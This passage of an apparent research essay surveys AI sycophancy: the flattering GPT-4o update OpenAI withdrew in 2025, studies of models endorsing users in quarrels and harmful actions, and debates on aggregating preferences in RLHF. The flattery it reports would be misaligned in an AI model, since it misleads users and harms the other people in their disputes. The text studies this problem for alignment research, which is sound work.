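The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI released it on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered people and validated their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (May 2025), the company explained that the update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update did well on the usual tests, and users in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

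A toy calculation shows how an extra signal can do this. Suppose the main reward scores a frank answer 1 point higher than a flattering one, while users' ratings score the flattering answer 0.5 points higher. If the developer adds the ratings with weight w, the frank answer leads by 1 − 0.5w, so the flattering answer scores higher when w is above 2.

Collecting more ratings from users gives a better estimate of what users like, but no more information about anyone else. If 60% of users prefer the flattering answer, a sample of 100 will usually give a figure within 10 points of that, and a sample of 10,000 within 1 point.

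OpenAI changed several things at once, so its account can't show how much of the flattery came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It does show that people can approve of a model in a short trial even though it has a problem that a few testers noticed.

### How often models take the user's side

Researchers used to measure sycophancy as agreement with false claims, for example that Nice is the capital of France. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) widened the idea to include flattering the user. In one of its examples, a user couldn't find a bin in a park, left bags of rubbish on a tree branch and asked whether that was wrong. GPT-4o called the user's intention to clean up "commendable". A human answered that the park has no bins because visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home.

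Across eight models, 76% of responses to personal questions offered emotional validation, compared with 22% of human answers. The models accepted the user's framing of the problem 90% of the time, and humans 60%. The researchers also found that datasets of human comparisons implicitly reward this kind of behaviour.

A larger study followed in *Science*. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models on three sets of prompts:

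| Prompts | Human answers endorsing the user's action | Models, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 3,027 general requests for advice | 39% | 48% more |
| 2,000 quarrels in which a Reddit community blamed the poster | 0%, by selection | 51% |
| 6,560 statements describing potentially harmful actions | No human answers | 47% |

The researchers' headline result is that models affirmed users 49% more often than humans did. That figure appears to be the average of 48, 51 and 47. If so, it is a gap in percentage points rather than a relative increase, and models endorsed about 87% of the actions in the first row.

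For the first and third rows, the researchers counted only responses that took a clear stance. The typical model took one on 885 of the 3,027 requests for advice and 1,432 of the 6,560 harmful statements. The 47% in the last row therefore means that roughly a tenth of all responses openly endorsed something harmful. That is still a lot, given that one of the statements is about forging a supervisor's signature. The overall pattern held when they also counted vaguer responses.

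The Reddit quarrels are the most relevant here because each involves a second person, but they come from a forum with its own customs and a mostly American outlook. Cheng and colleagues got similar results using crowd workers' judgments as the baseline, although those workers don't represent every culture either.

### What flattery does to a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute where the Reddit community had blamed them, then read a reply that either backed them or said they were in the wrong. In the third, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds.

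| Effect of the flattering reply | First imagined dispute | Second imagined dispute | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −21% | −10% |
| Rated quality of the response | about +9% | about +15% | about +9% |

Willingness to repair covered apologising, trying to make things better and changing one's own behaviour. In the real conflicts it fell by about half a point on a seven-point scale, a modest drop, though it came from a single conversation. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read the critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read the flattering one. Whether participants thought the advice came from a human or an AI made no significant difference to these effects.

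Participants trusted the flattering chatbot more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. They often described it as objective or fair. The flattering replies were also less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view, which may partly explain their effect.

The size of the effect is hard to interpret because it combines the effect of flattery with the effect of criticism. According to the preprint that Cheng, Lee and colleagues posted in 2025 under the same title, the flattering chatbot had instructions to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", while the other had instructions to treat them as the opposite. Since nobody heard the other side of the real conflicts, the critical chatbot may also have persuaded some blameless people to apologise.

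The ratings matter most for value learning, because participants rated the answers that made them less willing to make up with somebody more highly, and a reward model fitted to those ratings would favour such answers. Cheng and colleagues think that training on user satisfaction has probably already pushed models towards such answers, although they didn't test this by training a model on their participants' ratings.

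It is also unclear how easily users could correct for the problem. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes later work in which warning labels changed what people thought of a sycophantic system but did not reliably reduce its influence on them.

### Newer models and earlier training

Most of the models in these studies are now old. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) covers 102 models from 17 companies, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and others in use in September 2026. Every model gave more considerations for the user's position than against it, and there was no significant trend over time. This measure is looser than the Reddit test, since a model that offers three reasons for a sensible plan and two against it would count as sycophantic.

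Other results suggest that the amount of flattery varies with the model and how people access it. Wang, in *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, a five-week course project from January 2026, found less flattery in DeepSeek R1, a model that reasons at length before answering. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compares chat interfaces with the APIs that programmers use. Researchers generally test models through APIs, so their figures may not match what ordinary users see.

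In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) found that most of the sycophancy in three small open models was there before training on comparison data. They tested the models after each stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy. By the end of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, every model already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score it would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine cases, by an average of 4.2 points. On the test of social sycophancy, OLMo 3 went from 53% to 84% during fine-tuning and then to 88% after preference training.

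This doesn't rule out the comparisons as a partial cause of sycophancy. Judging by the models' internal activity, the chosen responses in all three models' preference data tended to be more sycophantic than the rejected ones. Many of the example answers also came from larger models that had been through preference training. Still, a developer who replaced every rater but kept the same example answers would probably end up with a sycophantic model.

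### People who are only mentioned

An answer can also wrong people who are neither users nor parties to a quarrel, for example by stereotyping them. Developers usually choose reward models by their scores on general benchmarks. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) tested whether models with higher scores are also fairer. They studied 27 models, 24 of which had published scores on RewardBench, a standard test of chat, reasoning and safety.

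Models with higher benchmark scores were better at recognising safe and moral behaviour, with a rank correlation of 0.80 (1 would mean that the two orderings matched exactly). They also tended to avoid stereotypes about race (0.56) and religion (0.52). The correlation for gender was −0.37, which is too weak in a sample of 24 to rule out chance, but there was no sign that higher-scoring models were less biased about gender.

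An average can hide biases that differ by topic. Skywork-8B, a popular reward model, looked almost neutral overall when it chose between a sentence that fits a stereotype and one that goes against it. But it chose the stereotype in about 64% of the pairs about gender and 58% of those about occupations, compared with 43% of those about race and 40% of those about religion.

One explanation is that developers have worked harder on race and religion. If so, better data can protect people who take no part in the rating, once somebody notices that they need protection. But the evidence for this is weak. The correlations for race and religion disappeared when Ghazaryan and Dönmez compared only models built on the same base model, so they may reflect developers' choice of base model. The results also changed with the wording of the prompt.

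### The same act between different people

Even a well-meaning rater can get a case wrong if she doesn't know how the people in it are related. In *How Social Relationships Shape Moral Wrongness Judgments* (2021), Brian Earp and colleagues asked 423 Americans what people in various relationships, such as siblings, housemates and romantic partners, should expect from each other. The expectations concerned care, reciprocity, hierarchy and mating. Another 1,320 people then judged how wrong certain actions were within particular relationships.

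The first group's expectations were a very good predictor of the second group's judgments, better than how closely the two people were related, how close they felt or how much they depended on each other. For example, people generally expect more care between siblings than between strangers, so a refusal to help seems worse from a brother than from a stranger.

These findings partly support the defenders, because strangers agreed closely enough about relationships for one group's answers to predict another's. A reward model could learn such shared expectations if the prompt describes the relationship. But the description usually comes from the user, who may call a colleague a friend when he thinks of her mainly as the person who writes his appraisal. A rater who reads only her message will apply the norms of friendship, though the colleague might have wanted the norms for bosses.

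### Better data or a different method

The defenders can reply that all the problems so far come from sampling or instructions. If users judge in their own favour, developers can ask other people instead. The Reddit verdicts that the models compare badly with are also judgments by individuals. Those voters could read each other's comments, but crowd workers gave similar verdicts, which shows that people can consider the other person in a quarrel without a debate, mainly provided they aren't part of the quarrel. This reply is strong, and it refutes the claim that individual judgments are bound to be self-centred.

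Developers can also choose raters who belong to the group an answer affects. *Jury Learning* (2022), by Mitchell Gordon and colleagues, describes a system that predicts how each annotator would label an online comment and lets a developer choose the jury whose predicted votes count. The juries that practitioners chose changed 14% of the system's decisions.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues went further and gave the affected people a veto, with a language model standing in for them. Their method starts with a user's message, such as one from a busy researcher who wants to let an AI write his peer reviews. The model lists others with a stake, in this case those who wrote the papers, the organiser who assigned the reviews and the researcher's partner. It then plays each of them, and the user, and marks whether each could accept a given response. Each training pair consists of a preferred response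 that everyone accepts and a rejected one that someone vetoes.

As a result, models cleared the poster in 34% of Reddit quarrels where the community blamed the poster, down from 75%. When models judged the same quarrel as told by each side in turn, they cleared both narrators 27% of the time, down from 63%. But the main model tested became more likely to condemn people whom the community had cleared. Some models also began answering as the injured party and describing their own hurt feelings, until the researchers added another round of training.

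Since the method trains on ordinary pairs, it is good evidence that comparisons can record a third party's point of view. But the third parties are characters the model plays, and the researchers warn that it may rely on stereotypes to play them.

A veto may also fail to settle the confidence case. The simulated colleague would rightly veto A unless he had given permission, but the simulated manager might veto B because she needs to plan the spring. With both responses vetoed, the method would produce no training pair. Giving everyone the same veto treats the manager's interest in the information the same as the colleague's claim to decide who gets it. A developer could give the colleague's veto priority, but she would first have to understand how his claim differs from the manager's interest.

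Even with impartial raters or vetoes, whoever judges the response usually has only the user's side of the story. When two people separately describe the same quarrel to a model and it clears both, part of the reason may be that each left out the worst of their own behaviour. A human rater who saw only one account could make the same mistake in good faith. This supports the critics' objection to asking people one at a time, because the two parties could correct each other in a shared conversation.

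Discussion changes moral judgments, so raters might answer differently if they talked to each other. In *Many Heads Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2022), Anita Keshmirian, Ophelia Deroy and Bahador Bahrami had groups of four or five people judge dilemmas privately, then together, then privately again. In each dilemma, somebody broke a moral principle to benefit a larger number of people. The groups found this acceptable more often than their members did on average when judging privately, both before and after the discussion. The researchers suggest that deciding together makes people less anxious about breaking a norm.

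If the same thing happened in the confidence case, a panel of raters might be more willing to tell the manager than the same people judging alone, since a better schedule helps the whole team. But a discussion among people who have nothing to lose is quite different from one that includes the colleague. No experiment seems to have compared these conditions directly by having the same people rate AI responses as the user, as a bystander and as the person under discussion, both alone and after talking, so it is hard to say how much of the problem would remain after a developer had fixed the sample and the instructions.

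Some of this problem would remain even if the raters were impartial and well informed. They could estimate whether the colleague would mind, and a panel that includes people with serious illnesses could probably estimate it better. But only the colleague can give permission, and even a perfect estimate of his reaction doesn't replace it.

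## Whether adding up individual preferences loses what people share

Even if a developer knew exactly how strongly the user, her manager and her colleague each felt about telling the secret, an assistant that serves all three would need one ranking of the options, so the developer would have to combine their preferences. The most common proposal is to score each option for each person and add up the scores. RLHF does this only roughly, because pooled comparisons rank responses by a voting rule called the Borda count. There is still a strong case for adding up the scores.

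### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi published the best-known argument for adding up individual preferences. It covers gambles as well as guaranteed outcomes, because people rarely know exactly what a choice will lead to. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) set out its two assumptions in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*.

The first is that each person's ranking of gambles, and the overall ranking, obey expected utility theory. Such a ranking covers every pair of gambles and has no cycles. Mixing the same chance of a third gamble into two others doesn't change their order, and nothing is infinitely better or worse than anything else. The second assumption is ex-ante Pareto. If one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. It follows that, for some positive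 weights w, the overall ranking is

U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

A simplified version of the proof uses only two coins. Ann and Bob might each get a day off. The overall value is A if only Ann gets one, B if only Bob does, x if both do and 0 if neither does. The first coin gives both of them a day off on heads and neither on tails, so it is worth x/2. The second gives Ann a day off on heads and Bob one on tails, so it is worth A/2 + B/2. Each of them has a 50% chance of a day off with either coin. If they care only about their own day off, neither minds which coin we toss, so by Pareto the coins are equally good and x = A + B.

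Harsanyi's theorem appeals to people who want an AI system to serve everyone. *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a forum post about what a benevolent AI should maximise, argues that any alternative to adding up preferences can lead the AI to choose something that is bad for everyone.

But the theorem doesn't say what the weights should be, and Amartya Sen objected that it adds up utilities, which may not measure well-being. In one of Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's examples, utility is the square root of well-being. Two people with 5 units of well-being each then have a total utility of about 4.5, while one person with 10 and another with nothing have about 3.2, although total well-being is 10 in both cases. In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves defends Harsanyi by denying that well-being has a precise quantity of its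 own that utility could fail to match.

Fairness causes a different problem. Suppose Ann and Bob would benefit equally from a day off, but only one of them can have it. Under expected utility theory, tossing a coin for it is as good as giving it to Ann. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the toss is better because it gives Bob a fair chance. A defender of the theory can treat "Ann wins a fair toss" and "Ann simply gets it" as different outcomes, just as economists can treat the last apple as a different option from an apple with another beside it.

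*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) points out that the weights also have to stay the same in every situation, and that the theorem assumes everyone agrees on the probabilities. Because the weights are fixed, the colleague gets no more weight in a decision about his surgery than in one about the office coffee. His wishes about the surgery prevail only if he feels strongly enough to outweigh everyone who would like to know about it.

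### When people care about each other

The argument with the coins relied on Ann and Bob caring only about themselves. If Ann would hate to have a day off while Bob works, she prefers the first coin, and the argument fails. The theorem still holds, because *Harsanyi's aggregation theorem without selfish preferences* (1986) proves it without assuming selfishness, but adding up preferences like Ann's can give a strange answer.

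Suppose option X gives Ann 3 units and option Y gives Bob 2. Cara gains nothing from either, but she cares about Bob's gain as much as he does.

| | Ann | Bob | Cara | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, own gains only | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Y, own gains only | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| X, full preferences | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Y, full preferences | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

X wins by 3 to 2 if we count only what people gain themselves, but Y wins by 4 to 3 if we count everything they care about. Bob's gain counts twice, once for him and once for his friend, so Ann loses because he has a friend and she doesn't.

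The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made this objection in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977). He distinguished personal preferences, about what we ourselves do or get, from external preferences, about what other people do or get. According to BLTC Research's *Preference*, he thought that treating people with equal consideration and respect requires ignoring the external ones. His examples include people who don't swim but want the town to build a pool because they admire swimmers. The objection is strongest when the external preference is hostile. If enough people want a minority to have less, a simple sum will give the minority less, even if nobody else gains.

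Harsanyi accepted part of this. In a 1982 essay he excluded antisocial preferences, such as sadism, envy and malice, because he thought utilitarianism rests on goodwill towards others and so can't require anyone to help satisfy ill will. That would still leave Cara's vote in. But a decade later, in a note to *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, he wrote that the social utility function should leave out all external preferences. In the same work he insisted that altruism is real and that parents who sacrifice for their children act mainly for the children's sake. So on his view, a mother's concern for her child belongs in her own utility function but not in the social total.

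Leaving out external preferences can override a unanimous choice, although avoiding that was the main attraction of Harsanyi's theorem. Suppose two parents each give up 2 units so that their son gains 3. If we count only people's own gains and losses, the total falls by 1, so the sacrifice is rejected. But if each parent cares about the son's gain as much as their own, each comes out 1 ahead by their own preferences, and the son is 3 ahead. All three therefore prefer the sacrifice, and nobody else is affected.

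The two cases seem to differ in who bears the burden. The parents' concern for their son burdens only them, while Cara's concern for Bob burdens Ann. A rule that let people's concern for others justify burdens on themselves, but not on third parties, would give the intuitive answer in both cases, though it would no longer simply add up preferences.

An RLHF developer who took Dworkin's exclusion of external preferences literally would have to discard most of the data. A paid rater who picks the discreet response for the colleague's sake has an external preference, since she gains nothing from it. It makes more sense to treat her choice as a judgment. If a hundred raters think the colleague would be wronged, the developer has a hundred pieces of evidence about one wrong, rather than a hundred people who would be wronged.

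Sen showed in 1970 that preferences about other people's lives can cause problems even when they aren't added up. In his example, a prude and a lewd man have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude most wants nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the lewd man enjoy it. The lewd man most wants the prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it.

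Suppose each man can choose between reading the book himself and nobody reading it. Then the lewd man reading it ranks above nobody reading it, and nobody reading it ranks above the prude reading it. But both men prefer the prude reading it to the lewd man reading it, so the ranking is circular. This is the liberal paradox, in which even a minimal right to decide one's own affairs can conflict with respect for unanimous preferences. If we ignore what each man wants the other to read, the conflict disappears and the lewd man reads the book, though both men would prefer that the prude read it. The colleague's say over his own medical news is a right of this kind, and a sum of preferences leaves it out.

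### Goods that people can only have together

Harsanyi's Pareto assumption makes the value of an outcome depend entirely on how good it is for each individual. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk call this ethical individualism. The philosopher Charles Taylor argued against a similar view in *Irreducibly Social Goods* (1990).

Some public goods fit individualism well. A dam protects a whole valley, and no resident can exclude a neighbour from that protection, but we can still work out its value house by house. Taylor thinks a shared language is different. A remark means something only because other people use the same words in connected ways, so no speaker has a share of the language that she could enjoy by herself.

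An open friendship is social in another way, because part of its value is that both friends understand it as something between them. Two colleagues who like and admire each other but hide it don't have a friendship, even though their feelings could be as warm as those of any two friends and would add up to the same total.

The individualist can reply that a language that did nobody any good would have no value. A utility function can also take a whole social situation as its input, including the fact that two people both know they are friends. This seems correct, so Taylor's argument doesn't show that such goods are impossible to represent. But to represent them, the individualist has to ask people about the whole situation.

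Suppose 1,000 people speak a minority language. Each of them gains 1 unit of convenience from getting an assistant's replies in the majority language, whatever the others do. If they all switch, their language dies out and each loses 3 units. If a developer asks each person which reply they prefer, all 1,000 will choose the one in the majority language. If she asks whether they want the whole community to switch, all 1,000 will say no. Both votes add up individual preferences, so the difference comes from the question. In RLHF, developers normally ask the first kind of question.

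### Voting theory and pooled comparisons

In these examples, the developer knew everyone's preferences. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 examine what happens when she has only a pool of comparisons from people who disagree.

Three raters of the confidence case might rank the answers like this:

- First rater: tell the manager, ask the colleague, stay silent
- Second rater: ask the colleague, stay silent, tell the manager
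- Third rater: stay silent, tell the manager, ask the colleague

The third rater thinks asking would put pressure on a sick man. Telling beats asking, asking beats silence, and silence beats telling, each by two votes to one. Each rater is consistent, but the majority preferences form a Condorcet cycle, which no scores can reproduce.

Liu, Long and colleagues proved in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) that, without ties, a reward model can match every majority preference if and only if those preferences contain no such cycles. With three responses, cycles arise in about 6% of the possible ways to divide raters among the six rankings. With three or more raters, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. This result assumes that raters draw their rankings at random, with limits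 on how strongly they favour any response. A chatbot can write thousands of near-identical answers to one prompt, so a cycle somewhere is unsurprising, but a cycle among paraphrases hardly matters.

Nash learning from human feedback can represent cycles because it predicts choices between pairs and doesn't need a single score. Liu and colleagues showed that it gives a mixture of answers whenever no single response beats all the others. This works well for preserving minority tastes when people ask which novel to read. In the example above, however, the assistant would give each answer a third of the time, so one user in three would hear that she should tell the manager.

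In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) study how much average utility an alignment method can lose. They assume that each rater has her own utilities and her own Bradley-Terry model. RLHF fits a single model to all the raters, and so serves what they call a "mythical user". A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method delivers. If each person gives one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below about β/2, where β is how sharply people's choices respond to differences in utility. When β is 5, this bound is about 2.5, so average utility could be only about 40% of the best achievable.

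Nash learning reaches this limit. RLHF's distortion is at least about β, and it can grow exponentially with β when the developer limits how far the model may move from its starting point. The loss on a typical dataset may be far smaller than in these worst cases. But reducing distortion doesn't determine which preferences should count toward the average. Even a method with a perfect distortion of 1 would choose Y over X in the earlier example, because Cara's concern for Bob is part of her utility.

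*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, June 2026) also considers which differences between responses a reward model can represent. The model scores each response from a list of features, so two responses with the same features get the same score, even if people clearly prefer one of them. More detailed features remove this error, but they also expose cycles in people's preferences that no score can fit. The paper splits a reward model's avoidable error into these two parts and tests the split on preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot dialogues. The total error was often lowest with a medium amount of detail.

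This shouldn't put developers off adding a feature for consent. A model that fits its data perfectly can ignore any extra feature, so more detail can't raise the lowest error it could reach. The medium optimum must come from how the models were fitted or from restrictions on their scores. (Dong and colleagues also describe Liu's theorem as being about a growing pool of raters, but the theorem is about a growing number of responses.)

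People's backgrounds also affect their ratings. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, a 2026 AAAI paper, Ali, Zhao and colleagues collected 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Participants judged answers to prompts about gender, and men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. The researchers trained separate models on feedback from women and men, liberals and conservatives, and White and Black participants. Within each pair, the models differed by roughly 3 to 5 percentage points on toxicity or emotional awareness. Since each group had its own model, the study can't show whose views would dominate a model trained on everyone's ratings.

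The study did find that the method of combining ratings mattered more. Training on every rating reduced toxicity scores by 0.242, and training on average ratings reduced them by 0.229. Training on the majority rating reduced them by 0.158, and training only on items where all raters agreed reduced them by 0.039. Averaging and majority voting both produce one label per item, so the difference between them probably arises because majority voting discards information about degree. Another AI model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the results, although it agreed with human experts 85% of the time.

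These four studies are mainly about disagreement. If every rater had the same ranking, there would be no cycle and no difference between groups, but all the raters could still be wrong about what the colleague is owed. Distortion is the problem closest to social reasons, because a person with a strong claim may belong to a small minority, and votes don't show how strongly its members feel.

Pooling can also lose the reasons themselves. Suppose three raters agree that the user should tell the manager only if the colleague has consented and telling would help:

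| | Has he consented? | Would telling help? | Should she tell? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rater | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second rater | Yes | No | No |
| Third rater | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority accepts both reasons for telling but rejects the conclusion. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting rule satisfying a few mild conditions can always avoid this kind of inconsistency. A reward model trained on the raters' final answers would learn only the "no". A developer who also collected their answers to the first two questions would at least notice the conflict.

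### Vetoes and agreements

One alternative to adding up preferences is to give some people a veto. In Tan and colleagues' example of the copyrighted short stories, suppose 1,000 users gain 1 unit each, while ten authors lose 20 each. The total rises by 800. Giving the authors six times the weight would make the total negative, but with 2,000 users it would be positive again. Tan and colleagues suggest letting the copyright holders refuse, whatever the totals.

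Giving people a veto over the use of their work might be justified in two ways. Mutual respect may require taking people's claims to their own work seriously, or a veto may be a policy that everyone would prefer once they understood its advantages and drawbacks. People with a veto can also give permission. An author can license her stories, just as the colleague can release the user from her promise.

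It is hard to decide what the veto should cover. An author who can block copies of her stories shouldn't be able to block bad reviews of them, even though a bad review may hurt her more. The developer has to decide what belongs to whom before anyone votes, and can't work that out from how strong people's preferences are.

Contractualism is one account of where such claims come from. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon argues that an act is wrong if every principle permitting it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. In his best-known example, a worker called Jones is receiving painful electric shocks in a television station, and rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup match for millions of viewers. Adding up the complaints would favour the viewers if there were enough of them. Scanlon instead compares complaints one person at a time, and no single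 viewer has a complaint as serious as Jones's.

This method has trouble when the complaints are equal. If a lifeboat can reach either one swimmer or five, each swimmer has the same complaint about being left behind, but most people think the boat should go to the five. Scanlon allows the extra people to break the tie. His critics suspect that this reintroduces counting people.

Tan and colleagues propose setting an AI system's standards by negotiation, arguing that people can agree on standards more easily than on one scale for everybody's preferences. But real negotiations reflect bargaining power, so the result is only as fair as the starting positions. Where negotiation would be too slow, Tan and colleagues suggest following norms that people would hypothetically agree to. An assistant could do this for minor matters, but revealing the colleague's secret would need his actual permission.

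### Deliberation

Other procedures ask people to help write the standards. In Collective Constitutional AI, a 2023 experiment by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, about 1,000 Americans contributed 1,127 statements of principle for a chatbot and cast 38,252 votes on them. The researchers looked for statements with support across different groups of voters, turned them into a constitution and trained a model on it. About half of this constitution overlapped with the one Anthropic had written. The model showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's version, and did about as well on tests of language and mathematics.

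Here, people voted on general principles, and any participant could add new ones. But they couldn't reply to each other, so the votes record how much agreement already existed. Selecting principles with broad support also removed some of the hardest questions. One group of voters wanted the AI to put the needs of marginalised communities first and another wanted it to put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare, but the constitution included neither principle.

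In *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation* (2024), Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked small groups of people in Britain to write down their opinions on political questions, such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafted several statements of each group's shared view. A reward model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule that can handle Condorcet cycles picked the winner. The members then criticised the winning statement in writing, and the system revised it.

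The experiments involved 5,734 people. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and agreement within the groups rose by about 8 percentage points. The revised statements gave noticeable weight to the minority's criticisms, so the system did more than report what most people thought. The system still used a reward model and a vote, which suggests that preference-based methods can be useful inside a procedure that also collects reasons.

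It is harder to say whether the participants' reasons changed. They exchanged views only through the system, and the main measures were ratings of positions and statements. Someone who moved towards the group might have heard a better argument or wanted to fit in. Moral graph elicitation records reasons more directly, but its participants don't debate them with each other.

Older research on face-to-face deliberation gives some indirect evidence. Christian List, Robert Luskin, James Fishkin and Iain McLean (2013) studied deliberative polls, in which random samples of citizens read about an issue and discuss it. Afterwards, more people's rankings fitted along a single line, such as from least to most public spending, even where they still disagreed about the best point on it. In the confidence case, the line might run from silence through asking to telling. If discussion convinced the third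 rater that asking needn't pressure the colleague, she might rank silence first, asking second and telling third. Asking would then beat both alternatives by two votes to one, ending the cycle.

This suggests that people came to see the question in similar terms, which simple conformity wouldn't explain very well. But the discussion may be only part of the cause. Robert Goodin and Simon Niemeyer (2003) followed a citizens' jury on the future of a road through an Australian rainforest and found that the jurors' attitudes changed more while they were gathering information than during the formal debate.

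A developer could test whether a discussion changed participants' reasons by asking them, before and after it, whether they would reveal the secret with and without the colleague's permission. If they all moved towards silence in both cases, the discussion would have changed their votes but made them no more responsive to his consent. If they became more willing to tell when he had agreed and less willing when he hadn't, they would probably have learned something about why the secret mattered.
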